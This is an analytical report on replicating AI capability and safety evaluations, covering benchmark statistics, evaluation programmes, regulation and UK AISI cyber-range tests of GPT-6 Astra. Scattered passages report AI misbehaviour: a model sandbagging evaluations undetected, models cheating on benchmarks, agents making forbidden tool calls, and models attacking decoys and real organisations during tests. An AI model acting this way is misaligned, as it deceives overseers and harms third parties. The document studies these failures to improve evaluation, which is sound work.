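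The FrontierMath benchmark shows how funding can complicate independent testing. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which Epoch agreed to withhold the solutions. Epoch can use those 50 to test whether a model does worse when its developer has never had the answers.

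The set of 50 problems is too small to reveal a modest advantage. If a model scores around 25%, the standard error of the difference between its scores on these problems and on the other 250 is about 6.7 points, so a gap would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also has the text of the 50 problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, although nobody has shown that it did.

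Epoch may test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. A second team therefore could not repeat the test unless OpenAI agreed.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement in December. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know the details. Epoch later admitted that it had "not communicated clearly enough", and said that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Despite the funding, Epoch still published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised. But readers could not judge the arrangement until they knew about it, so a structured replication should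 disclose before the first run who paid, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers.

### How many questions and runs

The number of questions depends on the smallest error the checkers want to catch. Suppose a company announces 80% and the checkers want to detect a difference of 5 points. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real 5-point difference four times out of five. For two independent runs on different questions, each run needs about

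n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

questions, where p is the score and d the difference. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.32/0.0025, or about 1,000.

If both runs use the same questions, the checkers can compare the results question by question. Questions that both runs got right, or both got wrong, then drop out of the comparison. In the formula, D, the share of questions on which the two runs disagree, replaces 2p(1 − p):

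n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D/d²

The paired design needs about 470 questions if the runs disagree on 15% of them, and about 310 if they disagree on 10%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is enough for the paired design at 15% disagreement but too few for the independent design. But checkers can only pair the results if the developer publishes which tasks its model solved, and launch announcements usually give only the total.

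Pairing results by question also guards against false alarms. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 maths problems without changing anything. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. A question-by-question test found no significant difference between any two runs.

Repeated runs can help when a benchmark has too few questions. Epoch runs most models 16 times on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which cuts the variation due to the model's changing answers to about a quarter of that in a single run. But more runs cannot make up for a narrow or faulty set of questions.

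The choice of questions also matters. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, tested whether Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got worse after its launch, as users often suspect of new models. In a trial of 2,336 questions, with four attempts at each, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on about 97%. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model sometimes missed and ran them every day with a fixed harness and a preregistered threshold for declaring a change. The model averaged 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Neither change met the threshold. The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so the test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change on these questions. The project did not check Anthropic's launch scores, but it shows that one person can run a small study of this kind.

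### Two teams, one publication rule

A 5% risk of a false alarm on each claim adds up over many claims. Suppose that 4 of 60 claims are wrong by 5 points and the other 56 are correct. With 80% power, the checkers would catch about 3 of the 4 wrong claims and wrongly fail about 3 of the 56 correct ones. About 6 of the 60 claims, or 10%, would fail, although only about 7% were wrong.

A second team can retest the six to separate real errors from false alarms. This would clear nearly all the false alarms, but it would also miss some real errors, since each real error has only an 80% chance of failing again. The two teams can follow the same protocol, but they should use separate machines and accounts and write their own scoring code, because a fault in a shared host or in shared code for extracting answers can mislead them both.

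The teams then publish the result whatever it is, so confirmations get published as well as failed replications. ARC Prize's policy requires publication within 30 days of a model's release, or of the end of the test if the model is already public, and no sponsor can delay it. The foundation may leave out a reasoning level that it could not test reliably, but it must explain why.

The protocol also has to define success, because the overall finding can depend on the definition. When Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. For a benchmark score, "no significant difference" is a poor definition, because a test with very few questions would confirm almost any claim. A better rule might be that a claim fails if both teams' 95% intervals lie below the announced score, and passes if both lie within 5 points of it. Any other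 result would be unresolved.

How closely two scores must match should depend on the number of tasks in the test. ARC Prize accepts a new high score on ARC-AGI-2 from an outside submission if its scores on the public and semi-private tasks differ by no more than 3 points. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If those tasks were drawn at random, a system that scores 50% would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and an honest entry would miss the 3-point range about half the time. ARC Prize has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets, which may reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

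At ARC Prize, the board investigates suspected rule violations with advice from a panel of academics, and can remove a score or ban the company from future tests. The panel reviews the policy but not each result, so a developer that disputed a score would have to appeal to the organisation that produced it. SCORE's independent editors are a better model for enforcement.

### What existing programmes already do

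Four programmes have some of these parts. Three of them, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, Princeton's HAL and ARC Prize, test models. The fourth, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, has run in most years since 2018 and asks volunteers to choose a published research paper, try to reproduce its main claims and submit a report for peer review.

| | Epoch AI's hub | HAL | ARC Prize Verified | Reproducibility Challenge |
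|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to test | Epoch, favouring leading models | HAL's team and people who submit agents | The foundation | The volunteers |
| Harness | Fixed and published | Shared, with several scaffolds | Fixed and published | Depends on the paper |
| Held-out questions | Most of FrontierMath | None in its SWE-bench test | Yes | Not usually relevant |
| Runs | Often 8 or 16 | Usually one | One | Varies |
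| Evidence released | Most transcripts | Transcripts | Public-task outputs and game replays | A report, usually with code |

None of them randomly selects which claims to test. HAL did choose its 50 SWE-bench tasks at random, which makes the tasks representative of the benchmark but doesn't affect which companies' claims get tested. Its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* marks a result as verified when HAL's team has reproduced it, yet 31 of the 33 entries list only one run.

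ARC Prize comes closest to the full design, with hidden tasks, a publication deadline and outside advisers. *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* discloses that five AI companies donated to the ARC Prize Foundation's latest benchmark. To limit conflicts of interest, the foundation gives donors no access to the hidden tasks and keeps staff with a stake in a company out of decisions about testing it. But it chooses the models at its discretion, tests them only on its own puzzles, and caps each run at $10,000. Epoch repeats its tests far more often, but its benchmarking page lists no comparable publication deadline. A structured replication could combine Epoch's repeated runs with ARC Prize's publication deadline and add a random draw of claims, which would be new.

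### When a finding was right but has expired

A planned retest can also show how well older findings describe new models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the set-ups behind 50 widely cited language-model findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

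By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. In one case, researchers found in 2023 that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any.

This does not mean that 44% of the findings were wrong. The 2023 result can be accurate for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but not for models released three years later. To show that the original finding was wrong, someone would have to rerun the original model or find a fault in the original work. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion still holds after models and tools have changed. For example, a company's claim to have the best coding model can be true when it is made and lose its currency as soon as a rival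 releases a better one.

Some conclusions are too broad from the start. Turner (2026), in a post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 study that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Turner objects only to applying the result to AI in general, not to the study's design.

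The 44% is also a poor guide to companies' capability claims. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, not a random sample, and most of the expired ones were about things models could not do, such as counting letters. Newer models tend to overcome such failures, whereas a launch announcement usually describes something a model can do.

Checkers often have little time to test the original model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study that audited its own results, reports that the provider had permanently retired ten of its 15 models by the time the researchers tried to query them again, about two months after the measurements. The researchers could still reanalyse the surviving raw outputs, but nobody could rerun those ten models through that provider. A structured replication of a commercial model therefore has to start soon after the launch and produce records that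 are still usable once the model is gone.

### What reporting standards add

Two proposed standards specify what those records should contain. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, lists the minimum settings for a rerun, which for any test are the temperature and the maximum output length. For an agent test, the card adds the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. It also labels each score as first-party or third-party and flags scores that differ by more than 5%. The minimum list omits the hardware and the random seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, so two runs with identical cards may still differ.

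The cards have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but at the time of the study it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database. Although some evaluators may have had plans that the database missed, readers of the public record could not check whether an evaluator had changed the method after seeing the results.

Rollout Cards, by Masters and colleagues, preserves the run itself. Each card records the task, the agent's actions, the responses it got, the timing and any failures, along with the scoring rule and what that rule left out. Readers can then apply a different rule to the same run without running the agent again. Masters and colleagues reanalysed saved records from GAP, a project on whether agents use tools safely. In 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe, the agent had made forbidden tool calls.

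Publishing complete records can expose held-out questions, because a transcript usually contains the question. Epoch publishes FrontierMath transcripts only for ten public problems, and readers of its other logs must pass a test designed to keep out bots that might collect the questions for training. Rollout Cards allows redacted or restricted records if the card lists what is missing and why. For hidden questions, a second team or an auditor could read the full transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and publish its findings without the questions.

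## What replication adds to safety and policy decisions

Companies and governments also use capability scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, what safeguards it needs and whether to buy it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties certain capabilities to required safeguards. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

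While testing the model that became GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that it had. The company released the model two days later, relying on its claim that safeguards would keep users from getting it to use its dangerous skills.

### What the rules require

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to run evaluations that others could reproduce, with enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. They also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found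 none.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it launches a model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require it to hire any.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows the California model. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, but the governor signed it on condition that legislators rewrite it to follow California's law more closely. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without rerunning any tests, so an audit may not check the scores.

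None of these four requires a second team to repeat the developer's tests before a release. U.S. federal agencies also use evaluations when they buy AI, and NIST has an agreement to support that testing with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026 but is not releasing it. Without access to the framework, outsiders cannot check whether a test met its standard.

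### Claims that a model cannot do something

Safety decisions often rest on claims that a model cannot do something, such as break into a well-defended network. These claims are harder to check than the claims of success that public checkers mostly test, such as a record score or a program that supposedly works, and the incentives around them are different.

A developer that wants to advertise its model's abilities has every reason to get the best out of it. When the developer wants to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, a low score is more convenient, because the model then needs fewer safeguards and can go on sale sooner. A half-hearted test is enough to produce a low score, even if nobody intends to mislead. Faults in the test can also lower the score, as errors in the answer key did in the physics benchmarks. Such an error makes the model look less capable in a launch announcement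 but safer in a safety report.

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Suppose a model fails a hacking test 12 times in a row. By the formula used above for Epoch AI's eight comparisons, its true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

An attacker who made ten independent attempts with such a model would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. This calculation accounts only for chance, and the attacker may also have a better scaffold, more computing time or a better prompt than the tester had.

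Limits on computing time can hide an ability in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The February estimate capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models soon did better than the institute had projected.

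Claims that no AI model can do a task can also become outdated within weeks. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation The Last Ones in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No model had then completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, although with so few attempts the rise from three to six could be due to chance.

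A model might also fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI staff pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This does not show that it does so unprompted. But if it did, a second team running the same test would probably get the same low score and treat it as confirmation.

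Few outsiders can test claims about a model's hacking ability, because a model used through an ordinary account will usually refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests. Outsiders also have less incentive to run these tests, because a post reporting that a model failed to hack anything will not attract millions of views. Governments and developers will therefore have to pay for most of these checks.

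### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, the network had no planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

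Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division. It had no human help and no internet access, and the institute had switched off its cyber safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost:

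| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

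GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the 2.5 million limit behind the February estimate. If the $50 run cost the same per token as the median one, it used about 22 million. Under the February limit, the institute would probably have seen 12 failures and could have concluded that the model could not break in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures call for the same caution, since Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought that model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

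The successes are much firmer evidence, but they came from an easier test than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, much like an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to test attacks from outside the network and from a foothold inside it separately in the next version.

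Other conditions made the attack easier. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. Windows' virtualisation-based security, which includes a feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. But the network was small and had no real users or cloud systems, which gave the models fewer ways in.

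More runs on the same network would add little, because 12 successes in 12 attempts already show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, by the same 95% standard. A second team that ran the same software would also repeat the router mistake and might never notice it.

A useful replication would need the corrected network or, preferably, a new one built by different people to the same specification. The second team would also need the same version of the model with its safeguards off, the scaffold, the prompts, the limits on time and tokens, and the transcripts, which would help them see which successes depended on the mistake. At the median prices, repeating all 23 completed Astra runs would cost about $6,700. The network took five months to design, build and secure, so most of the expense and delay would come from building another one.

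A different builder would also remove a question about independence. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer OpenAI's security models to its customers, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. SpecterOps now has a commercial interest in showing that OpenAI's models are good at hacking, though AISI ran the tests itself and nothing suggests that the partnership affected the result.

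AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. A model can reach that level either by exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems or by carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's test addresses only the second. A sceptic could question whether a network that lacks security staff and some standard protections counts as hardened, or whether obtaining one particular password is a general goal. It is easier to argue that the attack was new, because the models did original research.

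A second outside evaluator found a similar jump in skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on difficult challenges involving real software and hardware rose to 39%, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges labelled "Elite", but it would be risky to treat that as the limit of their ability. Both models did better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones, so the labels evidently do not match how difficult the challenges are for models.

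The rating also matters less to the public than the claim that the safeguards work. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch. The safeguards were off, so the result shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, but not how often they fail. A separate replication would have to test that.

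### A US evaluation of a Chinese model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used had held-out questions: PortBench, a programming test CAISI built, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2.

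The evaluation took several precautions that a rerun needs. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that CAISI ran the published weights on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. This avoided the faults that a hosting company can introduce. On PortBench, DeepSeek scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also noted that DeepSeek did better on the tests in DeepSeek's own announcement than on CAISI's tests.

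A programmer commenting on the result thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was less capable on unfamiliar tasks. The programmer also acknowledged a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models to be best on tests only it can run. An evaluator can also favour one model unintentionally, by looking harder for faults in the test when that model scores badly.

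The suspicion has some basis. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates". But a biased evaluator might have left out the 2026 report's finding that DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison.

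The ARC Prize Foundation owns ARC-AGI-2, one of the two held-out tests, and could check that part of the government's result. PortBench, the other test, is weaker evidence because outsiders can't inspect its questions. Since DeepSeek's weights are public, a laboratory in another country could write its own private programming test and run both models on it. If a Chinese laboratory found a similar gap, the accusation of bias would be much less convincing.

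A quick test is of little use to anyone outside government if officials can decide afterwards whether to publish the results. A former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government.

### Scores that repeat and still mislead

Replication can show that a score is stable without showing that it measures what a decision-maker cares about. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried about contamination, it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on that version.

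Another team would very likely get 100% on the original test too. The 61-point gap is only a rough measure of contamination, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Still, someone judging how Astra would handle flaws that nobody has written about should give more weight to the 39% score on recent flaws. OpenAI based its Critical rating partly on other evidence. Its experts watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

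Programming scores have a similar weakness. For METR's March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and, as a control, the 47 original human solutions, without knowing the source of each. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval therefore got an adjusted score of 50%.

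Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. The adjusted approval rates averaged 24.2 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style and others for breaking other code or not fixing the bug.

A rerun of the benchmark would not have revealed this. A government that took a score of 60% to mean that a model can fix 60% of real bugs would overestimate how much programming work the model could take over. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a rejected solution. METR also found that approval rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result is too fragile for forecasting. When METR included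 only models that were the best at the time of their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

Cheating by models makes scores even harder to interpret. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. It cites Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored.

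Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly. They altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass, making any pass evidence of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often, though that pattern may not hold for every newer model. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, although OpenAI ran this test on its own models.

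NIST points out that cheating also distorts comparisons, because a model that follows the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't. A buyer who chose by benchmark score might pick the less trustworthy model, and repeating the same test would only make that choice look safer. The remedy is to read the transcripts and try a different test of the same skill.

### Objections to replicating safety tests

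Publishing a realistic hacking test could help criminals, and running one is dangerous, so every replication creates another opportunity for an accident. In July 2026 AISI found that models it was testing had tried to attack real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that 17 of the 19 cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

But a replication doesn't have to be public. Two government institutes could exchange their simulated networks under a confidentiality agreement and keep the models off the internet, as AISI did with Zero Energy. They could still publish the number of runs, the limits on the model and any mistakes in the setup. The danger is a good reason to repeat only the tests that a decision depends on.

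Lack of time is a more practical difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing the model's Critical rating, which left outsiders no time to rerun the evaluations before launch. Developers can solve much of this problem by giving testers access before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and a second team could have rerun the evaluations during that time.

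Testers can also be quick once they have a model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on 16 July. It describes the weights, due by 27 July, as not yet published, so the two institutes apparently finished within 11 days. Because they worked together, their evaluation does not count as two independent checks, but it shows that a focused test of one kind of risk need not take months. A replication that arrives after launch can still change a decision about a hosted model, because the developer can tighten safeguards or restrict access. Developers cannot do this with open weights that people have already downloaded, so the case for checking before release is strongest for open-weight models.

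Developers may object that outside testing exposes trade secrets. Testers need to run the model, but the weights can stay on the developer's computers. Reading the model's full reasoning is more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from it how the developer trained the model. A developer could limit that access to a few vetted people in a secure room. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study data and models without receiving copies of them. At least one large developer accepts outside testing in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments.

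Evaluators have a conflict of interest whoever pays them. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to embarrass it, and government money brings political interests, as the announcement about DeepSeek showed. A common fund could separate payment from results if developers paid into it but could not choose their own evaluator. Publishing every result would make it harder to reward favourable ones. These measures would reduce the conflict but not remove it, so agreement between evaluators with opposing interests would still be stronger evidence than two reports paid for by the same side.

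The hardest objection to answer is that a successful check gives false assurance. If two teams fail to make a model do something dangerous, officials may treat the question as settled, although both teams may have used too few tokens or the same weak scaffold. The teams can reduce this risk by reporting how hard they tried and the highest success rate consistent with their failures. After 12 failures, they would report "no more than 22% under these conditions" instead of "cannot do it". They can also give the result an expiry date and repeat the test when a better scaffold appears.

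Officials may still remember only that the model passed. AISI described its Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much. Two failed attempts to find a dangerous skill also do not establish the most a model can do. If a release decision depends on knowing that limit, it should also require safeguards that would hold if the testers were wrong.
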